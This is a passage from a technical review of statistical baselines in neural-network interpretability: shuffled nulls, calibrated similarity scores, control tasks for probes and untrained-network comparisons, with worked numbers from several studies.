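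The 140 weekday prompts have a similar structure, because each template shifts its seven activations together. A shuffle across all 140 prompts could give one "day" three sentences from the same template and none from another, so the shuffled centroids would differ partly because of the templates. Shuffling the seven names within each template is a better way to test whether activations carry information about the day. A test of the calendar order has to apply the same reassignment in all 20 templates, which again gives the 360 orders.

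Smoothly varying concepts such as years are not exchangeable, even when their representations do not form a circle. A small p-value from shuffling the years therefore rejects only the hypothesis that their order is irrelevant.

### What each null preserves

The table compares the most common null models. The last column gives the most that a score above the null can establish.

| Null model | What stays the same | What a higher real score establishes |
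|---|---|---|
| Day names shuffled prompt by prompt | All activations, number of prompts per day | Activations differ between days |
| Names shuffled over whole centroids | The centroids and their distances | The order of the days matters |
| Each coordinate shuffled separately across inputs | The distribution of each coordinate | Coordinates depend on one another |
| Random subspace of equal rank | The activations, number of directions | The subspace is unusual among all subspaces |
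| Random data with the same covariance | The variance in every direction | There is structure beyond covariance |
| Random data with the same smoothness | Distances between neighbouring values | There is structure beyond gradual change |

(An untrained network is also a null model, one that preserves the architecture and the inputs, and a claim that a shape carries over between two sets of prompts needs a null that breaks the pairing between them.)

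In 2017, Elsayed and Cunningham proposed testing brain recordings against surrogates that match simpler features of the data, such as correlations across times and neurons. For representations of calendar years, a surrogate matched on smoothness is easy to build. We take the 99 steps between the centroids of 100 successive years, choose at random whether to reverse each one, and add them up again. This keeps the exact distances between neighbouring years but removes any large-scale turn. If the steps are about equally long, the surrogate behaves like a random walk, in which a circle with one full turn accounts for 61% of the variance on average. In that case, a share of 60% in the real data is no evidence of a circle, even if it far exceeds the share in shuffled years.

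Random subspaces are an especially weak null for claims about variance. A random plane in 4,096 dimensions holds an average of 2/4,096 of the variance, or 0.05%, for any dataset. A weekday plane with 5% of the variance would hold 100 times as much, but a circle fitted to seven centroids of isotropic noise already accounts for a third of their variance. Unlike the weekday plane, the random plane is not fitted to the days and mostly covers directions with little variance.

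### Random directions and the size of an edit

Random subspaces are more useful as a reference for interventions, where the researcher alters the activations in a subspace and observes the output. The alterations in the random subspaces then also have to match the original alteration in size. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the step that turns the last activation into logits in ten language models. Xu divided the directions of the activation into 20 equal bands according to how strongly this step amplifies them, and replaced the activation's component in the least amplified band with its average. For comparison, Xu made the same replacement in eight random subspaces with the same number of directions.

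Earlier work had found that removing the weakest band raises the model's error more than removing a random subspace of equal rank. But the band may simply have held more of the activation, making its removal a bigger change, so Xu rescaled each random change to match the length of the band's change in each document. After rescaling, removing the band moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average it affected the predicted probabilities and the error several times as much. The effect on the probabilities exceeded that of the random references in only 47 to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess error. Eight random references are too few for a rank-based test, whose smallest possible p-value would be 1/9. Xu's intervals come from resampling the 1,024 test documents.

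Even a null that matches the geometry of the activations can be too weak, because its random directions do not come from the fitting procedure that produced the direction under test. Matching the covariance of the data does make the comparison much stricter. If ten of 2,048 directions share half the variance, a direction drawn uniformly at random holds 0.05% of the total variance on average, while one drawn with the covariance of the data holds about 2.5%.

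In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had settled on a particular wrong option. The sentence raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, although their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. To test whether the explanation still depended on the sentence internally, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that separate prompts naming one option from prompts naming another. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions recovered the difference between such prompts with an R² of 0.955 on held-out questions. Editing the activations along them changed the start of the explanation more than editing along a covariance-matched random direction did, for all three random seeds.

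With only that control, the result would have counted as evidence that the explanation uses the information. But Eftekharizadeh also ran the same fitting procedure with scrambled option labels, and the resulting directions reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect with edits of similar size. This failed a criterion set before the test, that the scrambled directions should reproduce reliably less than half of the effect. A likely reason for the overlap is that a scrambled fit still combines real differences between prompts with different expert opinions, so its direction matches how the activations shift when the opinion changes in any way. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the criterion on one measure, but its real and scrambled edits differed in size, which weakens the causal interpretation.

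### A hierarchy of nulls for 141 hypotheses

In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) applied several nulls, in order of strictness, to many claims. The claims concern scGPT and Geneformer, two networks that are trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells and represent each gene as a vector. Over 52 rounds, a program driven by a language model proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about how these vectors are arranged, using earlier results to choose later hypotheses. Many of the hypotheses were that some geometric measure can distinguish pairs of genes in which one regulates the other from other pairs.

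The nulls were:

- shuffled features, with each coordinate permuted across genes;
- shuffled labels, which change the pairs that count as regulatory;
- rewired graphs, which link each gene to as many neighbours as before, but to different ones;
- labels shuffled only among gene pairs with similar numbers of neighbours and similar co-expression, meaning how closely their activity rises and falls together;
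- a strict audit, which compares the real score with the highest 95th percentile that any of the nulls produces.

| Stage | Hypotheses remaining |
|---|---|
| Tested | 141 |
| Result at least in the predicted direction | about 40 |
| Survived the main null for that hypothesis | about 27 |
| Survived the strict audit | fewer than 15 |

About 70 of the other hypotheses failed clearly and 30 were inconclusive. At least 15 hypotheses showed large raw effects that vanished under strict nulls. One curvature measure improved the identification of regulatory pairs in all 24 comparisons, but the improvement did not exceed the null in any of the six combinations of tissue and data split.

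The choice of null also affected whether the test detected loops in the gene vectors. Against shuffled features, scGPT had significantly more loop structure in 11 of 12 layers for lung tissue and in all 12 for two other datasets. Against rewired graphs, none of 24 tests was significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on which genes are neighbours and are not a deeper property of the geometry. However, the second result is hard to interpret because random rewiring connects genes that are far apart and can create many long loops, so the test could miss real loops.

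Co-expression explained part of another result. A distance measured along the network of neighbouring genes identified regulatory pairs better than straight-line distance did, by 0.017 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Against the null matched on co-expression, the gain shrank to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of three datasets. Adding biological annotations to the best-performing measure raised its raw score from 0.094 to 0.134 above the baseline but made the evidence weaker. Without the annotations, the measure beat its nulls in every combination of tissue and split; with them, it did so in none of nine.

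The strict audit guards against a poorly chosen null but doesn't correct for the number of hypotheses tested. If all 141 were false, about seven would still pass a valid test at p < 0.05. Kendiukhov provides some protection against these false positives by requiring that a finding hold across tissues and on genes left out of the fitting. Most of the surviving findings depended on immune tissue, where the margin over the strictest null averaged +0.012, compared with −0.008 and −0.023 for the two lung datasets.

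### Chance similarity between networks

Null models have also changed a debate about whether different networks learn the same geometry. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network processes images and another text. As evidence, they showed that vision and language models are more similar when the language model is more capable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that similarity scores rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common.

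One cause is width. Suppose n inputs give activations with d₁ coordinates in one network and d₂ in another, all independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of the cross-covariance matrix averages products of unrelated numbers. It is zero on average, but its square averages 1/(n − 1). The matrix has d₁d₂ entries, so the expected sum of their squares is

d₁d₂/(n − 1).

A popular score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), divides this sum by the corresponding quantities for each network alone. For two unrelated networks of equal width d, the result is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.20 at a width of 256, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.80 at 4,096. (Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, so their chance levels are lower.)

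For unrelated networks, a score based on nearest neighbours has the same expected value at any width. The score is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common. If the networks are unrelated and there are n inputs, each neighbour in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in the other, so the expected overlap is k/(n − 1). With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, that is just under 1%.

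The other cause is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. If there are M pairs of layers, and chance scores have mean μ and spread σ, the expected maximum is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), where C is a constant. If the pairs were independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum would be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 pairs and 3.9 for 10,000. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the maximum grows more slowly than this, but it still increases with the number of pairs.

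Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling which input in one network corresponds to which input in the other. They apply the same shuffle to all layers, take the maximum over layer pairs each time, and sort the K shuffled maxima together with the real one. The threshold τ is the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201 values. The calibrated score is

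max(0, (s − τ)/(s_max − τ)),

where s is the real score and s_max is the highest possible one. It is zero if the real score does not exceed the threshold, and perfect agreement still scores 1. Calibration can change a ranking. A pair of small networks with a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.02 gets 0.29, while a pair of large ones with a raw score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.45 gets only 0.18.

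In simulations with unrelated data, raw CKA rose with width while the calibrated score stayed at zero, and false positives remained at or below 5%. A second simulation used unrelated networks with 2 to 128 layers. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still inflated the scores of deep networks, but calibrating the maximum itself did not.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original comparison for 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of data (1,024 images with captions) and controlling the false discovery rate across the pairs. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a distance based on the best rotation between the two representations, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, and for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only short distances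 showed no agreement after calibration, so the networks seem to match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart they are. Results for video and language models were similar, although neighbour overlap rose with the language model's capability only for the larger video models.

Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same global geometry necessarily have the same neighbours. They report little evidence for global convergence, but this does not rule it out, and a correlation of 0.45 is not zero.

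### Replies to the calibrated result

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length, and counts the links that two networks share. After the same calibration, this overlap also rose with capability. Giving less weight to shared links whose lengths differed weakened the agreement and flattened the trend, both for the tree and for the neighbours. However, the stricter settings penalise small differences heavily. At the middle one, a shared link whose relative length differs by 1% between the networks counts as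 only 0.37 of a link.

The minimum spanning tree may capture less global structure than it seems to, because it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links were of this kind. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance, but had no established trend with model size.

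Shi and colleagues also question the calibration. The chance level of CKA for a pair of layers is the geometric mean of their effective dimensions divided by n − 1, so it varies across layers. In the shuffled data, the maximum tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best in the real data. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, and another pair has no real similarity and a chance level of 0.40. The threshold is then about 0.40, and the calibrated score is 0.17. If a larger model raises the second pair's chance level to 0.48, the calibrated score drops to 0.04, even though the first pair is as similar as before.

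They tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA over all layer pairs.

| Family | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. The trend remained for Pythia, where the highest chance level grew more slowly than the raw score. When Shi and colleagues compared only middle layers or only last layers, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. A version of CKA with a chance level of zero at every layer also kept its trend. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their evidence is weak for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, which have only three model sizes each. Three sizes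 can be ranked in only six ways, so no trend in either family can reach a p-value below 1/6.

The evidence for local convergence has also been challenged. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the link between neighbour overlap and language performance weakens when the test set grows from 1,024 image-text pairs to a million. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop in overlap on larger test sets to a change of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours among a million inputs are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. In their measurements, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell by a factor of 11, from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The chance level fell by a factor of 64, so overlap relative to chance rose from about 2 times to 14 times.

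Preprocessing done before any shuffling can also reverse the trends, which is a problem for both sides. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values in the activations before scaling each activation to unit length. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping and compared the middle layers of BLOOMZ models with vision models, the trend in CKA changed from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. Both measures already had the average shuffled score subtracted, so correcting for chance did not prevent either reversal.

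## Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe can score well because it has memorised its examples, or because the inputs already have the structure and almost any network would preserve it. Researchers measure memorisation by fitting the same probe to random labels, which is called a control task. They also fit the probe to an untrained network to measure how much the inputs and the architecture contribute.

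### A random tag for every word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method for probes that predict a word's part of speech. The probe takes a word's activation and predicts one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assign each distinct word a random tag, with common tags more likely, and use that tag wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can get these tags right only by identifying the word and recalling its tag.

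Each word has the same random tag wherever it occurs, so memorising the tags also helps on new sentences. The highest possible control accuracy is the share of test words that occurred in the training sentences, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which are small neural networks, on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They added a second task, in which the probe finds the word that each word depends on in the sentence's syntax tree. In the control version, each distinct word always follows the same one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The linear-type probe for this task is bilinear because it compares two activations. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

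| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Tree links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Tree links | Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

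The large multilayer probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on parts of speech but memorised far more of the random tags. It beat the linear probe by 3.3 points on tree links, but it scored higher on the random task than on the real one, so this gain may come from memorising.

Shrinking the probe to ten dimensions barely reduced accuracy and raised selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training and was the usual way to constrain a probe, did not consistently raise selectivity. At a moderate setting, it lowered the multilayer probe's selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 4.1.

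Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. One explanation is that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps the probe predict both real and random tags.

### What selectivity measures

That explanation suggests a weakness in control tasks, because control accuracy depends on how clearly the activations identify each word as well as on the probe. The problem appeared in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which probes a language model through prompts. Its method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper therefore questions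 the assumption that random labels measure the probe alone.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real one. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for the control task memorises the vocabulary and guesses the most frequent tag for unknown words. Low selectivity therefore shows only that memorising words could have produced most of a probe's score, and the probe may still have used grammar.

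We can build the same kind of control for a shape. For the weekday circle, each day gets a random place on the circle and keeps it in every prompt. A general linear probe in 4,096 dimensions scores 1 on the real circle and 1 on the random one, so its selectivity is 0. For Kantamneni and Tegmark's linear fit to 100 numbers, it is about 0.5, and for the belief states of Mess3, nearly the whole real score remains. (The random trees of the orthogonal structural probe are also a control task.)

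The random labels need to follow whatever regularity the probe could exploit, which is not always the word's identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether inserting an activation into another run recovers the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position in the reasoning.

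The paper uses two controls. One gives all activations at a position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes all other information. Against the second control, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes and averaged 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. (The scale is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, and 0.5 is guessing.)

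As a control, *Refit the Probe* (2026) moves whole series of labels from one sequence to another. In one task, the label is whether a running count is odd or even. Control accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes reached at least 0.9997. This rules out position as the explanation for the real probes' accuracy, but it does not measure memorising, because even the most flexible probe cannot predict labels on new sequences when those labels came from unrelated sequences. In Hewitt and Liang's design, a memorised word appears again in the test set, so selectivity is not comparable between the two designs.

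### Closer checks on syntactic probes

A probe can also pass a control task while relying on a cue that is only correlated with the structure. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested this for the structural probe, which builds a sentence tree from distances between activations. Words linked in the tree are often adjacent, so a probe could get many links right by joining neighbours.

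Researchers trained probes on ordinary English sentences, using activations from Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large, and then tested them on 80,000 constructed sentences. In some, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", they added adverbs to separate the subject and verb. At a distance of three words, the probe's accuracy in linking the two had fallen by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". Accuracy also fell for deeply nested links, but the predictability of the words made little difference.

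The probes nevertheless found far more correct links than a baseline that used only word distance, and more than the raw activations did. Word distance therefore biases the structural probe but does not explain most of its success. The cause of the bias is harder to establish, because the probe's accuracy is the same under three possible explanations. The fit may be at fault, since most links in the training sentences are between adjacent words. The networks may instead encode the tree on a curved surface that no linear map can flatten, or they may represent the longer links poorly.

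Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether models with better probe scores are also better at grammar. They fitted three syntactic probes to 32 models and measured how often each model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a closely matched ungrammatical one. They added a control probe because better models might do well on both measures for reasons unrelated to syntax. The control probe takes pairs of words with the same part of speech and predicts the distance between their vectors in GloVe, an older set of word embeddings that ignores context.

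None of the syntactic probes significantly predicted overall accuracy on the grammar test. The structural probe came closest, with p = 0.12, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. With 32 models, only correlations above about 0.35 are significant, so the lack of significance is weak evidence against a relationship.

Of the 13 kinds of grammatical contrast, only agreement between pronouns and the nouns they refer to was significantly related to the scores of two of the probes. Agarwal and colleagues distrust that result because the control probe correlated strongly with accuracy on irregular word forms, although there is no reason to expect the two to be related. However, adding the control probe to the regression for pronouns hardly changed the structural probe's coefficient (from 0.165 to 0.168). The control probe therefore does not account for the pronoun result, but its correlation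 with accuracy on irregular forms shows that such correlations can arise between unrelated measures.

### The same network before training

In the untrained-network control, researchers give the same architecture random weights, run it on the same inputs, and repeat the whole analysis. The trained and untrained networks differ only in their weights, so any difference in score must come from training.

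In an untrained language model, each weekday starts as an independent random vector, so the seven centroids lie close to a regular simplex. A general linear probe therefore scores 1 with or without training. Only a test of how the centroids are arranged, such as the orthonormal reverse fit, can show what training added.

The comparison also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. If they keep the trained token embeddings and randomise only the later layers, a circle of months could survive in the control, because Karkada and colleagues found one in word embeddings alone. The control would still show what the later layers add, but not what training as a whole adds. Partly trained versions of the network can show when the structure appeared.

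### Dead salmons in BERT and Pythia

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested a random version of BERT on 300 sentences from film reviews. A correction for multiple tests removed the chance correlations with sentiment. But multiple testing does not explain why a simple probe on the same sentences predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation, which scores each sentence with a probe that was not fitted to it.

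The paper therefore repeats three probing experiments and compares each trained network with 100 randomised ones. The first predicts the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from each sentence's average activation, and the second predicts parts of speech in 500 sentences. The third uses data from an earlier study by Gurnee and Tegmark to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and its randomised networks keep their trained embeddings.

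| Experiment | Trained network against guessing | Trained network against randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | Large effects in every layer | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech, BERT | Large effects | Only middle layers significantly better, with much smaller effects |
| Location, Pythia-160M | About 100 standard deviations above guessing, at the embeddings | About 25 standard deviations above, in the final layers |

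A random network can carry sentiment because it gives each word a fairly consistent vector. The average of those vectors reflects which words occur, and words such as "awful" and "excellent" reveal a lot about a review. The trained BERT's advantage grew in later layers, so the sentiment result shows only that the test could not detect any addition from training, not that there was none. The researchers similarly warn against concluding that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech, much of which is already in the word itself and survives random layers.

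For locations, the embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. It fell to about 0.38 after the randomised layers and stayed slightly higher after the trained ones. The gap of 25 standard deviations is measured against the spread among randomised networks, which can be tiny when they all start from the same embeddings, so even a small difference in R² can be many standard deviations. The result is strong evidence that the trained layers contribute to the representation of location, but most of the readable map was already in the embeddings. Those embeddings were also trained, so the experiment does not show that an entirely untrained network would have a map.

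The 100 randomised networks also limit the test, because no p-value can be smaller than 1/101, or about 0.0099. That is low enough if only one layer is tested, but a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require a p-value of at most 0.0042, which no layer could reach.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same problem affects methods that do not start from a chosen concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large set, and researchers hope each direction, or feature, stands for one concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers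 of the same mean and variance.

The researchers scored each feature by having a language model describe it from texts in which it was active, then testing whether the description could be used to distinguish correctly marked words from incorrectly marked ones. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and randomised models overlapped. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. When the researchers gave a word a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. High scores therefore seem to require little more than a consistent vector for each word.

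The features still differed. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the randomised models most remained tied to one or a few words. A measure of how many different words activate a feature can therefore reveal a difference that the description scores do not show.

### Why random features are so readable

Sentiment and parts of speech are easy to read from a random network because single words are enough to predict them. Kutluozen and colleagues start from a more general mathematical result that any smooth quantity can be read from a random network if the network is wide enough.

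Take a target z, such as an object's position in an image, and a family of random functions of the input. If z is smooth enough, we can write it as a weighted average over all the functions in the family. A network with d random features contains only a sample of d functions, but the same weighted average over this sample approximates z, and its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. This average is a linear readout of the features. For k targets, a total squared error of at most ε is possible with probability at least 1 − δ once

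d ≥ kK²R²/(εδ),

where K is the largest value a feature can take and R measures how hard the target is for this family of functions. Halving the permitted error doubles the required width, and no training is necessary.

The result matters for shapes because the cosine and sine of a smoothly varying angle also vary smoothly. A linear probe can therefore recover a circle from a wide random network that receives the angle of a clock hand, even when the activations follow a different, highly curved path.

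### Reverse predictivity, its ceiling and spectral concentration

Kutluozen and colleagues propose measures that depend on the arrangement of the activations. They write the activation for input x as

f(x) = Az(x) + μ + ε(x),

where z holds the factors, such as positions, Az is the part of the activation that is linear in them, μ is the mean when z has mean zero, and ε is everything uncorrelated with z. Reverse predictivity is then

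tr(A Cov(z) Aᵀ) / [tr(A Cov(z) Aᵀ) + tr Cov(ε)],

or the variance linear in the factors divided by the total. Suppose two factors each have an axis of their own with variance 1, and 98 further directions, uncorrelated with them, also have variance 1. A probe recovers both factors perfectly, but reverse predictivity is only 2/100.

The ceiling depends on the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the principal components. With r independent factors out of d dimensions, it is

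C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r)/(λ₁ + … + λ_d).

Dividing reverse predictivity by C_r gives the variance the factors explain as a fraction of the most they could explain. This fraction is easier to compare between networks whose variance is spread differently.

To compute spectral concentration, we find the fraction of variance in each of the first r principal components that a linear function of the factors explains, and average these fractions. The average gives every component equal weight, regardless of its variance. Suppose r = 2, the components have variances 9 and 1, and two factors linearly explain all of the first and none of the second. The factors then account for 90% of the variance in those components, but spectral concentration is 0.5.

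The last test is transfer, in which a probe fitted under one condition has to work under another. In the simulation with points from a square, the researchers fitted the probe to points near the middle and tested it on the outer ones. Random networks did not match trained ones at small and moderate widths but came close at large widths.

Spectral concentration also separated trained from random networks less clearly at large widths. In random networks, it rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at a width of 1,024, while in trained networks it stayed close to 1. Reverse predictivity still separated them, because the first two components of the widest random network accounted for little of its variance.

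The simulation also suggests why some trained networks align with their factors and others do not. The square's coordinates took a larger share of the variance when training penalised large weights, probably because reading weak directions requires large weights. When networks learn from unlabelled images, nothing comparable favours the factors a researcher happens to choose.

### Trained and untrained image encoders

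For a realistic test, the researchers created 10,000 scenes, each with four people and two animals in random positions. They rendered every layout in two styles, underwater and American West. They tried to recover the 12 position coordinates from DINOv3-B/16, a Meta network trained on unlabeled images. It represents each image as 768 numbers.

| Measure | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, R² with a fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
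| Linear probe, R² with a tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the ceiling, underwater style | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation, probe tested in the same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, probe tested in the other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

(The two correlations use the average over image patches, and the other rows use the network's summary vector.)

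The first two rows differ because of ridge regression's penalty on large weights. The untrained features had 14 to 29 times less total variance than the pretrained ones, so the same penalty constrained their probe much more. When the researchers tuned the penalty for each network by cross-validation, half of the apparent benefit of training disappeared. A comparison with an untrained network is therefore fair only if the penalty is tuned separately for each network.

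Reverse predictivity shows a much larger relative gap, about nine to one. The factors are also more concentrated in the pretrained network, where 17 components held 90% of the variance that the positions predict, compared with 55 to 59 in untrained networks. Even in the pretrained network, the positions account for only about a third of the share they could have. Larger DINOv3 models had better probe scores but lower reverse predictivity, which fell from 0.257 in the smallest model to 0.169 in the largest.

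The transfer result is good evidence that training added something general, because the gap between the pretrained and the untrained network was as large across styles as within one. The transferred probe is still far from accurate. With its output rescaled for the new style, its R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for untrained networks. Not every pretrained encoder has this advantage. CLIP, which learned from images with captions, had a cross-style correlation of 0.34, barely above the 0.31 of its untrained version.

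Untrained networks do best on large objects. With the fixed penalty, the untrained DINOv3 had an average R² of 0.41 for the people and 0.17 for the smaller animals. In an earlier set of images with a single cartoon face, the position and size of the face could be decoded as well from the untrained network as from the pretrained one. For the eyes and mouth, the untrained network's R² was at most 0.23, while the pretrained network's was 0.67 to 0.99.

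A raw-pixel baseline makes the evidence for learned structure look weaker. A linear probe recovered the positions from the raw pixels of images shrunk to 32 by 32, with an R² of 0.995. Reverse predictivity was 0.17, nearly as high as in the pretrained network. Averaged over the two styles, the positions accounted for 0.42 of the ceiling, compared with 0.31 for the pretrained network's summary vector and 0.47 for its patch average. The untrained network apparently loses much of the structure in the pixels. The pretrained network's advantage over the untrained one therefore shows that training matters, but not that the pretrained network organises positions better than the image it received.

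### When the untrained network scores higher

On three standard image datasets with known factors, the untrained DINOv3 had higher reverse predictivity than the pretrained one. Each cell in the next table gives the pretrained value first and the untrained value second, except in the last column. The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², estimates how many directions share the variance. It is 1 if a single component holds all the variance and d if all d components hold equal amounts.

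| Images | Linear probe, R² | Reverse predictivity | Share of ceiling | Participation ratio | Reverse predictivity of raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 | 4.4 / 1.9 | 0.21 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 | 8.7 / 3.8 | 0.84 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 | 19.8 / 3.1 | 0.39 |

These images show one object against a plain background, so position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels. An untrained network whose representations stay close to its input keeps this simple geometry. Its representations also vary mainly along two to four directions, so a few factors can account for most of the variance. The pretrained network spreads its variance over more directions and represents many properties besides the listed factors. The factors can therefore be decoded better from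 the pretrained network on dSprites and MPI3D, even though they account for a smaller share of its variance.

Dividing by the ceiling corrects for this spread on MPI3D, where the first four components hold 35% of the pretrained network's variance and 96% of the untrained network's. The pretrained network then scores higher. On dSprites the ceilings are almost equal (0.81 and 0.82), so the division makes little difference. Closeness to the input cannot fully explain the dSprites result either, since the pixels themselves score only 0.21. The untrained network seems to have compressed the images into directions that happen to follow the factors.

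The reversal does not always occur. On dSprites, the untrained CLIP spread the images over about 19 directions, and the pretrained version scored higher, at 0.17 against 0.09. On photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes, both pretrained encoders also scored higher, reaching 0.28 to 0.36 of their ceilings compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for the untrained ones. Photographs vary in many more ways than a single rendered object, so an untrained network cannot score well just by preserving the main variation in its input.

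### Curved codes and the choice of coordinates

High reverse predictivity can thus result from simple inputs. If it is low, this shows only that the chosen factors, in the chosen coordinates, do not linearly account for most of the variance. The network may still encode the factors in low-variance directions that a later layer amplifies, or represent them faithfully along a curve.

Reverse predictivity depends heavily on the coordinates used to describe the months. Suppose the twelve month centroids form a perfect circle. Reverse predictivity is 1 if we describe each month by the cosine and sine of its angle, but only 0.31 if we use its number from 1 to 12, because a linear fit to month number misses most of the variation around the circle. A single factor can score at most 0.5 here, and dividing by that ceiling raises the score only to 0.63.

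Kutluozen and colleagues found that the way the factors are described can change which network comes out ahead. For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, the pretrained network was behind by 0.56 when they described cyclic factors by a cosine and a sine, but ahead by 0.08 when they described every factor by its place in a numbered list. In four of six combinations of encoder and image set, the same network was ahead under all three descriptions they tried.

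## Held-out tests

A general linear probe is flexible enough to place nine digits exactly on a circle. If it also correctly places a tenth digit that was not used in the fit, flexibility alone does not explain the result. How informative a held-out test is depends on what the researcher leaves out.

| Left out | What failure shows | What can still pass |
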